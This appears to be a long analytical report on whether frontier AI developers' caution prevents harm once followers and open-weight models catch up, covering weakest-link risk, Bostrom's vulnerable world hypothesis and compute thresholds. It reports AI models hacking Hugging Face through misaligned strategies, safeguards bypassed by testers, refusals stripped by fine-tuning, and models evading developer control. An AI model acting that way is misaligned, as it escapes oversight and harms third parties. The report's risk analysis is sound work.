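# Whether caution by leading AI developers is enough as frontier capability spreads

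## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A leading developer is an organisation whose best model is at or very near the frontier, and a follower is a developer that reaches a capability after a leading developer has. Many of the strongest followers publish their models as files that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on one widely used ranking of 1 September 2026, the top four models were available only through their developers' own services, and the next four could be downloaded. The capability lag is the time a follower's model takes to match a leader's. It is currently measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put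 the best downloadable model 93 days behind on 3 December.

Comparisons of this kind cover only released models. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. The followers are therefore probably further from the frontier than the published figures suggest, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

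The leading AI developers are holding something back. The question is whether their caution protects the public when other developers will build the same thing later, for less money and perhaps with fewer precautions.

### How developers make a model, and how it spreads

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model and adjusting them slightly after each batch, a vast number of times, until the outputs improve. Compute means the chips, software and data centres needed to train and run models.

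The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the compute. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text, pictures and other data for weeks or months, and the model acquires its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model with much less compute. Developers train it further on selected examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, which is called reinforcement learning. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. This matters here because someone who has the weights can use the same methods, with fairly little compute, to undo the refusals.

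An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. With a closed model, users send their requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for abuse, block a request or shut an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer loses this control by publishing the weights. Its account is notable because one of the two organisations behind it is Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. After publication, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and a single user who strips out its safety features can pass the altered copy to everyone else. The developer can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision.

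According to the same framework, though, running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and skill, so at the frontier the danger comes mostly from well-resourced actors. That is a fair point at any given time, but it weakens as time passes. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card have matched frontier performance within a year or less, a finding listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

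Capability also spreads through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs only those outputs, so this works even when the stronger model's weights are unpublished. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps followers catch up, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

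### The forms that caution takes

In this report, caution includes both a developer's safety work, testing and safeguards and its restraint, which means choosing not to train, release or use a system when it could. Forms of caution range from light to drastic.

Safety testing is the search for dangerous abilities and tendencies, ideally before release. One method is the uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has examined more than 30 frontier systems, ran such a study on viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for obtaining live virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol is still some way from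 producing live virus, but the result gives developers a reason to have safeguards.

Tests also miss some failures. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that it had given some of its own staff a model built for long-running tasks, and that the model failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

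Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on account holders. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort required differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Safeguards like these make attacks more difficult and expensive, but how much more depends heavily on the developer.

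A company that trusts neither its tests nor its safeguards can choose restricted release, giving the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026, or it can keep the model for internal use. But "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training.

Developers can go further by slowing down. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security first, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay its releases. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should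 keep scaling at maximum speed* recounts. By November he was proposing limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the shared measure would be perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Unlike a filter or a delayed launch, an industry-wide limit is something no company can put in place alone.

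The most drastic form is to stop training stronger models altogether. Some insiders at the leading companies now favour it, according to Mills.

### Two dangers

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI. An attack on a web browser is one example. When the makers of Firefox repair a security flaw, the repair becomes public before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who reads it can work out where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed one click from the victim. Researchers did this as a demonstration, but a criminal could download the same model, and no company could refuse the request or close the account. GLM-5.3 was also behind the frontier. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7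 months behind on cyber* that its cyber skills matched those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

Loss of control can occur without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes loss of control more likely. Experts disagree sharply about how likely a full loss of control is. Some think it implausible, and others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

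A much smaller event illustrates the mechanism. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a highly capable research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible, and the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

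Safeguards and restricted release can hinder misuse, because an attacker must first get access to the model. Withholding a model from the public does little against a danger that arises while the developer itself trains and runs it. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, came from a model that no outsider could use. Leading developers may be the first source of this kind of harm, well before any follower.

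Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that conclusion. However, the claim only compares two ways of releasing a model. It doesn't address whether ten developers training powerful systems are more dangerous than three. Tse and colleagues also say they will add the risk if evidence appears.

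The two dangers can overlap. A person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe such systems should be free. Someone with a downloaded model would face fewer obstacles to doing this.

### The argument in steps

The argument for doubting that the leaders' caution is enough has four premises and a conclusion. Titles in italics refer to the later sections that examine each premise.

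1. Once a leading developer has reached a dangerous capability, reaching it becomes cheaper for others. See *Measuring how far followers are behind* and *What DeepSeek-R1 showed about how long leads last*.
2. As the cost falls, more actors reach the capability. See *Estimating how many organisations will be able to build it*, *Checking the estimate against nuclear proliferation forecasts* and, for the routes, *Tracing how know-how leaves the leading labs*.
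3. Some of these actors are less careful than the leaders. See *Comparing the safety practices of followers and leaders*.
4. One failure by one of them may be enough to cause the harm. See *Why the least careful capable developer can decide the outcome*, and also *Judging whether stronger AI can defend against weaker dangerous AI*.
5. Therefore the leaders' caution alone does not prevent the harm.

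The fourth premise describes a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful of those able to cause the harm. The argument depends mostly on this premise. If it takes many failures to do serious damage, or if defenders can contain a single failure, then a few careless followers can do only minor harm and the conclusion does not follow. The word "may" also limits the argument. Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that the harm remains possible however careful the leaders are, but they do not show that it will happen or how soon.

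The list also rests on an unstated assumption that the capability threshold, the level of capability at which a stated kind of serious harm becomes possible, is fixed, so that the leaders pass it first and the followers pass it later. This is plausible for attacks on software, at least while the defences stay as they are. A browser flaw is just as dangerous when the model exploiting it is half a year behind the best. The assumption is much less secure for misaligned AI. Perhaps only the most capable systems of the day could escape human control, because stronger systems under human direction would catch anything weaker. In that case the threshold rises with the frontier, followers matter little while they remain behind, and nearly everything depends on how the leaders behave. *Deciding whether the danger lies only at the frontier* takes up this point.

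Nothing in the argument makes the leaders' caution pointless. A careless leader can cause the harm before premise 1 has had time to operate.

### What "enough" could mean

People who disagree about whether the leaders' caution is enough sometimes have different standards in mind.

The most demanding standard is prevention, which means the harm never happens. If all four premises hold, a leader cannot guarantee prevention through its own conduct, however strict. Others would have to adopt the same caution or lack the means to build the system, which is why Pachocki's proposal addresses the industry and not just OpenAI.

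A more modest standard is delay until defences exist. For the leader, the capability lag is a lead, or time it could use. The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Caution meets this standard if the defences are ready before the buffer runs out. The time needed to prepare them varies enormously with the danger. The defence against the Firefox attacks is to get each repair onto users' machines faster. Defence against a biological attack includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, networks for early detection and stockpiles of vaccines, and three months would not be long enough to do much of this. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harms, so having a defence nominally in place may not be enough to meet the standard.

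Delay is a problem for the leaders because they may need strong AI to build the defences. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that this need is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, along with his warning that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. A leader that trains a strong model but withholds it from the public can still use it for defence. If the leader stops training, it gives up that tool, and its lead shrinks as the followers continue.

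The third standard requires only that caution lower the probability of the harm, which makes it easy to meet and therefore easy to abuse. A leader that tests and guards its own model has removed one possible source of harm, and that is the only source as long as the leader alone has the capability. But anyone who relies on this standard has to say how far the probability falls, and from what level. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each release can look acceptable by that measure while the total risk rises. The acceptable probability also depends on how severe the harm is. A chance that a government might tolerate for a wave of costly cyberattacks could be far too high for an outcome from which nobody recovers.

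## Why the least careful capable developer can decide the outcome

How much one company's caution lowers the probability of a catastrophe depends on how its efforts combine with everyone else's. Economists have studied this problem for public goods, which everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A developer bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little and rely on the others. Whether the others can make up the shortfall depends on the kind of public good.

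### Weakest-link, summation and best-shot goods

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of public good, which Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates with the defence of a city. Protection is a summation good if it depends on the builders' total work on a single wall, so one builder's extra hours can make up for another's idleness. It is a weakest-link good if attackers come over the wall at its lowest point, so only the worst builder's effort counts. It is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so one excellent builder is enough.

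AI dangers fall under all three. Ordinary cybercrime is close to summation, since each extra attacker adds some damage and each careful developer removes some. A pandemic started with AI help is a weakest-link case, because one release of a pathogen could be enough. Loss of control is also a weakest-link case if any developer's system could escape for good. Finding a way to align AI systems is more like a best-shot good, because one successful group could solve the problem for everyone. AI Impacts (2016) classed it that way, alongside defence against asteroids. But an alignment solution makes a developer's systems safer only if that developer applies it.

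Varian also considers what happens as more agents join. When some agents find effort more burdensome than others, each newcomer makes a summation system more reliable but a weakest-link system less so, because eventually someone joins who finds care more burdensome than anyone before. If all the agents are identical, adding more does not make the weakest-link system less reliable. In this model, then, having many followers is dangerous because some will find care more burdensome than the leaders do.

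The incentives to be careful are mixed in Varian's weakest-link case. Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful agent, which is discouraging for a leader, but nobody can count on others to make up for their own neglect. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that people would shirk least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones, and its experiments confirmed this. That is somewhat reassuring about developers who want to avoid a disaster, but not about a terrorist with a downloaded model.

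### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Most AI dangers are not strict weakest-link cases, in which only the least careful developer matters, because a careful developer can have an accident and a careless one can be lucky. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest link as the extreme of a wider class of "weaker-link" goods. A simple probability model shows how a weaker-link case works.

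Suppose that n developers have a dangerous capability and that each has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, whatever the others do. One developer gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. All n get through with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

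If p is 1%, the chance is about 3% a year with three developers and about 26% a year with thirty. With three developers, it also reaches about 26% over ten years, so a small group is not safe indefinitely either.

When developers differ, each contributes its own factor to the product. Suppose three leaders are each at 0.1% a year and twenty followers are each at 2%. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

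| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Three leaders at 0.1%, twenty followers at 2% | 33.4% |
| The leaders halve their risk | 33.3% |
| The leaders eliminate their risk | 33.2% |
| One follower halves its risk | 32.8% |
| All the followers halve their risk | 18.5% |
| Ten of the followers never get the capability | 18.5% |

If a single follower halves its risk, the total risk falls about seven times as much as it would if all three leaders halved theirs. The leaders' caution mattered far more before any follower had the capability, when the total was 0.3% and the leaders could have halved it on their own.

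### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that developers fail independently, but AI developers copy one another's methods and build on the same published models, so many of them may share a hidden flaw. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the concern that AI agents with common components could fail in common ways. In the extreme case, thirty developers who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe either all fail together or all stay safe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1% instead of 26%. This kind of correlation lowers the risk when one failure is enough to do the harm, but raises it when sound systems could have contained a faulty one, because no sound systems would be left.

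Developers can also make one another more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that racing leaves less room for caution and that a larger number of capable developers makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. States might also sabotage rivals' AI projects or strike them pre-emptively. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that transparency and verification could reduce this danger. If p rises with n for reasons like these, the simple formula gives too low a figure.

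Unequal capability can reverse this result. A follower whose model is too weak to cause the harm has a p of zero, however careless it is. Suppose the leaders each carry the 2% risk because their systems are the most powerful, and the followers each carry only 0.1%. The total is then about 7.7%, and the leaders can cut it to 4.9% by halving their own risk. The original figures fit misuse better, but the reversed ones may fit loss of control, which *Deciding whether the danger lies only at the frontier* covers.

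Finally, people can stop a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. Software companies repair flaws, health authorities contain outbreaks and developers warn one another. Suppose such defences stop one in ten of the catastrophes that followers would otherwise cause in the original example. Each follower's risk falls from 2% to 1.8%, and the total risk falls by nearly three percentage points. Halving the leaders' own risk lowered the total by a tenth of a point. On these numbers, a leader that is already careful should work next on defences that protect against other developers' models.

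### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks the same question about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and black ones by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks luck, more than wise policy, explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

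Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery were enough. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret, and scientists elsewhere would have made the discovery anyway. Szilard's caution could have delayed the disaster without preventing it.

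The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably solve coordination problems between states. People's motives also vary widely: most people follow their own interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

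Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball under these conditions:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes").** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. The harm can be extremely easy to cause and moderate in size, as when hundreds of people each destroy a city. It can also be moderately easy and extreme. In one of his examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a pathogen that kills billions.
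- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so. Had either superpower been able to destroy the other's nuclear arsenal in one blow, fear alone might have started a war.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** The technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead in the mistaken belief that it was worth it. Bostrom recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for which scientists predicted 6 megatons and got 15.

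AI can fall under more than one type. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligent machines under Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes bigger risks. The other examples in the table follow from his definitions. The last column applies his general conclusion about what happens when one actor becomes more cautious.

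| Type | How AI could fit | Effect of one leader's extra caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | A small group uses a downloaded model to make a pandemic pathogen | Almost none once others have the capability |
| Type-2a | Companies or states launch unsafe systems for fear of losing a race | May not help much |
| Type-2b | Many developers each release a model that makes cyberattacks slightly cheaper | Almost none |
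| Type-0 | A misaligned system passes ordinary tests and its developer launches it in good faith | Could prevent the harm, unless less careful developers follow |

The table shows why Bostrom calls added caution a "weak and limited strategy" and where it is still useful. Caution works best against an honest mistake by the first developer to reach a capability, but even then some other measure is needed to deal with the developers who reach it later.

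Bostrom considers four more general remedies. One is to restrict technological development. Stopping it is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but society can slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. A second is to change what people want. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of people a black ball would require is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The formula above gives a similar result when n is large. If each actor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, one is practically certain with 1,000 actors, and the chance is still over 99% with 500. Limiting the number of capable actors therefore reduces the risk most while there are few of them.

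The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance, both in far stronger forms than exist today. Bostrom pictures a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious acts. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. The system could also protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control private life. A world government could prevent wars and arms races, but if the wrong people captured it, no rival state would remain as an example of a better way. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

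### When everyone means well

A developer that is neither malicious nor reckless can still cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a certain step alone. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial, which they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

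The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, with p now the probability that an agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In the paper's main example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

A developer can publish its model's weights without anyone else's agreement, and the release can't be undone. If ten developers have similar models and nine keep theirs closed, the tenth can still make the capability public because it sincerely believes openness does more good than harm. The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member can spoil a joint effort. An industry-wide limit on training, such as the one OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, could fail because of the developer least convinced of its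 value.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share information first, demand a higher estimated value before acting, or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of 1975 produced guidelines. AI developers would find a similar moratorium harder, since they are commercial rivals and some work in rival states.

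One objection to the unilateralist's curse is that progress has often come from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the successes better. The objection does have force in the dispute over open-weight models. If publishing a particular model is beneficial, having more potential publishers helps, because someone will probably publish it. The curse cannot settle whether publication is harmful, but it does mean that one developer's decision to publish is poor evidence that publication is wise.

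### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism of the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, because states have caused the worst man-made disasters so far. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and points out that a world state would have even more reason to crush dissent. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds the danger of a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism also enlarges the apocalyptic residual by radicalising its victims, though his main example is a character in a novel.

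These are strong reasons not to build the Panopticon, but they do not disprove the danger it is meant to prevent. For AI, much less intrusive measures may also work for a while. Bostrom notes that when a dangerous technology still requires special equipment, screening the few people who can use it makes a real difference. Frontier AI requires enormous numbers of chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking them and keeping dangerous model weights away from rogue actors. That would mean monitoring data centres and chip sales rather than everyone, but it would do little about models that people can already download.

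Other critics doubt that the world is becoming more vulnerable. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. It also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. The objection is fair, and newer evidence answers only part of it. The UK AI Security Institute's study of virus protocols and Epoch AI's browser attacks both show AI helping people with tasks that could be steps towards serious harm, but they don't show that more harm has occurred. However, if a single event is enough to cause a catastrophe, the record of past damage could look reassuring until it happens.

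Ćirković objects instead that random draws are a crude picture of technology. He thinks experts could identify dangerous lines of development in advance. Leading AI developers already do a little of this when they test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and everyone else can use the results to anticipate which dangerous abilities followers will soon have.

The most hopeful reply is that defence improves too. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, every dangerous technology probably has an antidote. Vaccines, protective equipment and stronger immune systems could all blunt an engineered pandemic. If so, faster progress would shorten the period between the danger and its antidote, and a leader's restraint might do harm by prolonging it.

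One reader objected, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, that discovering a defence is not the same as deploying it. Someone may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. The Firefox attacks, for example, exploited the delay between a repair and its deployment. The essay's author replied that an antidote must be cheap enough as well as powerful, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. Varian reaches a similar result, in which an attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's relative to what each has at stake. But an attacker willing to sacrifice anything to destroy civilisation will not give up, and defining an antidote as cheap and powerful enough does not show that every danger has one. *Judging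 whether stronger AI can defend against weaker dangerous AI* takes up that practical question.

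## Deciding whether the danger lies only at the frontier

How much the leaders' caution achieves depends on whether most of the risk comes from them or from the followers, which varies by danger. The judgement therefore has to start with how a given harm depends on capability.

### Three patterns

A fixed-threshold danger exists once a model reaches a certain level of ability, whatever other models can do. Help with making a pathogen is the clearest example, since a better model elsewhere does not make a virus less infectious. Each developer whose model reaches that level adds to the risk, even if others reached it earlier.

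A danger is relative if it depends on how capable a system is compared with other systems at the time. An AI system's attempt to seize power may be a relative danger, if people with stronger systems could stop it. In that case, a system that would have been unstoppable when it was the most capable in the world might be containable a year later, when stronger systems exist.

A first-arrival danger comes from reaching a capability that nobody has studied. The developer does not yet know what to test for, and the harm can happen during training or testing, before outsiders have heard of the model.

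*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute. Each year, better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also raise the performance that a given budget buys, including for the leader (the performance effect). If a harm requires a fixed level of performance, even small budgets will eventually suffice, as long as progress continues. But if it requires a system close to the best in the world, falling costs alone do not bring it within a small developer's reach, because the best systems keep improving too.

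### How much of the worst risk is at the frontier

The case for focusing on the frontier starts from the performance effect. Dangerous capabilities probably need high performance, so the biggest spenders will usually develop them first. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may make discoveries they do not share, which would widen their lead. In direct competition, even a small advantage can bring outsized rewards. A government that oversees a handful of large developers can therefore address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

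Stronger models can also protect against weaker ones. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) predicts that national regulation will fail and concludes that defenders need the best AI. That advice makes sense if the danger depends on how attackers' models compare with defenders', but much less sense if one success with a mediocre model is enough to cause serious harm.

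One argument that the danger does not lie only at the frontier is that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and everyone else caught up. Some harms may have a ceiling too. Once a cloned voice fools the victim's relatives, a better clone is of little extra use to the fraudster. A separate problem is that biology may favour the attacker so heavily that even a much better model could not provide a defence.

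It is harder to tell whether loss of control is a danger only at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues allow that models of a given performance could become "inherently uncontrollable". The danger would then have a fixed threshold, and every follower that reached it would create the danger again. Stronger systems might instead contain weaker ones, but only if the stronger systems are trustworthy and somebody is using them to keep watch. A leader that locks away its best model for safety is not using it to look for other developers' runaway systems.

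On balance, the view that the danger lies only at the frontier is most plausible for an AI takeover in the near future and least plausible for a biological attack. Even where this view holds, it holds only for a time, which is an important limit.

### Regulation by training compute

Several laws identify the most capable models by how much computation was used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26, and its duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law targets catastrophic risk, including expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade their developer's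 control. A federal reporting rule with the same threshold no longer applies because the government revoked the order that contained it.

Compute is a convenient stand-in for danger. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that regulators can measure it, detect it and deny people access to it, partly because so few companies make the chips. A developer can also estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold works only if dangerous models require large clusters of chips that the authorities monitor, and models below the threshold stay harmless.

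Developers might evade the monitoring by spreading one training run over many small clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though skilled adversaries might evade the providers. The condition that smaller models stay harmless is more doubtful, for at least four reasons.

- Post-training can add dangerous abilities cheaply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute. SB 53 counts it towards the total, but an extra 1% will seldom carry a model over the line.
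- Compression, including distillation, gives a small model much of a larger one's ability. The small model can stay under the threshold because the larger one's training run does not count against it.
- Inference, which means running a trained model, can make up for training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the illustration of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. The European and revoked American thresholds both ignore inference.
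- Specialised models can be tiny. An image generator with under a billion parameters (another word for weights) and audio generators with under ten million have produced fakes that people could identify only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better measure. But a regulator could not know this figure in advance, because users decide how long to run a model only after the developer releases it.

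None of these repairs would keep a fixed number right for long. For a fixed-threshold danger, the legal limit should fall every year, because the same capability takes less and less compute. In image recognition, the compute required halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after two and a half years. For a relative danger, the limit should rise with the frontier, or it will cover models that no longer stand out.

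The European threshold shows both errors. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold already and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities can take less compute. The Commission can amend the threshold, and its AI Office can designate a model based on capability alone. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, critics of SB 53 also worry that developers may deliberately stay just under the limit.

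People who want an international agreement also disagree about where to set compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. Their outright bans on training start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range, and one also bans post-training above 10^23. Ansari concludes that training compute works as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look but is not enough on its own. That seems right, and for dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, the screen will miss more models each year.

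### What small models can do

The best evidence on models far below these thresholds comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected the scores of more than 5,000 downloadable language models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Puri then calculated the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten a given average score by each date. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

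The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the result concerns middling ability rather than the frontier. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. But the newest Meta Llama models Puri examined date from 2024, and today's small models can presumably do more.

Puri then asked how much computing power a criminal would need to run such models. The study broke past disinformation campaigns, phishing attacks, voice-cloning frauds and deepfakes into the text, images and audio each would require. Puri measured the computing load of generating each item on a single older data-centre chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and ran repeated simulations with varied assumptions to get a range. For every type of attack, most of the range fell within the capacity of that one chip or of a high-end Apple desktop processor. Ten of the older chips,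 which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, had more than enough capacity for even the upper estimates for all the campaigns.

Lowering the thresholds to catch these uses would not work well, because a limit strict enough to stop fraud would also block legitimate work such as biology research. Puri measured five legitimate workloads, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls, and each needed more computing power than any of the simulated campaigns. With the compute for one ordinary biomedical experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

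All of this evidence concerns fairly ordinary misuse. Puri simulated the attacks without carrying them out, so the results show that criminals can afford the computing power, while the evidence that small models are good enough comes from other studies. In one that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models, which is consistent with a performance ceiling. The study does not show that a small model can help someone make a pathogen, but if one could, the compute required would probably not be an obstacle.

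### The incidents of summer 2026

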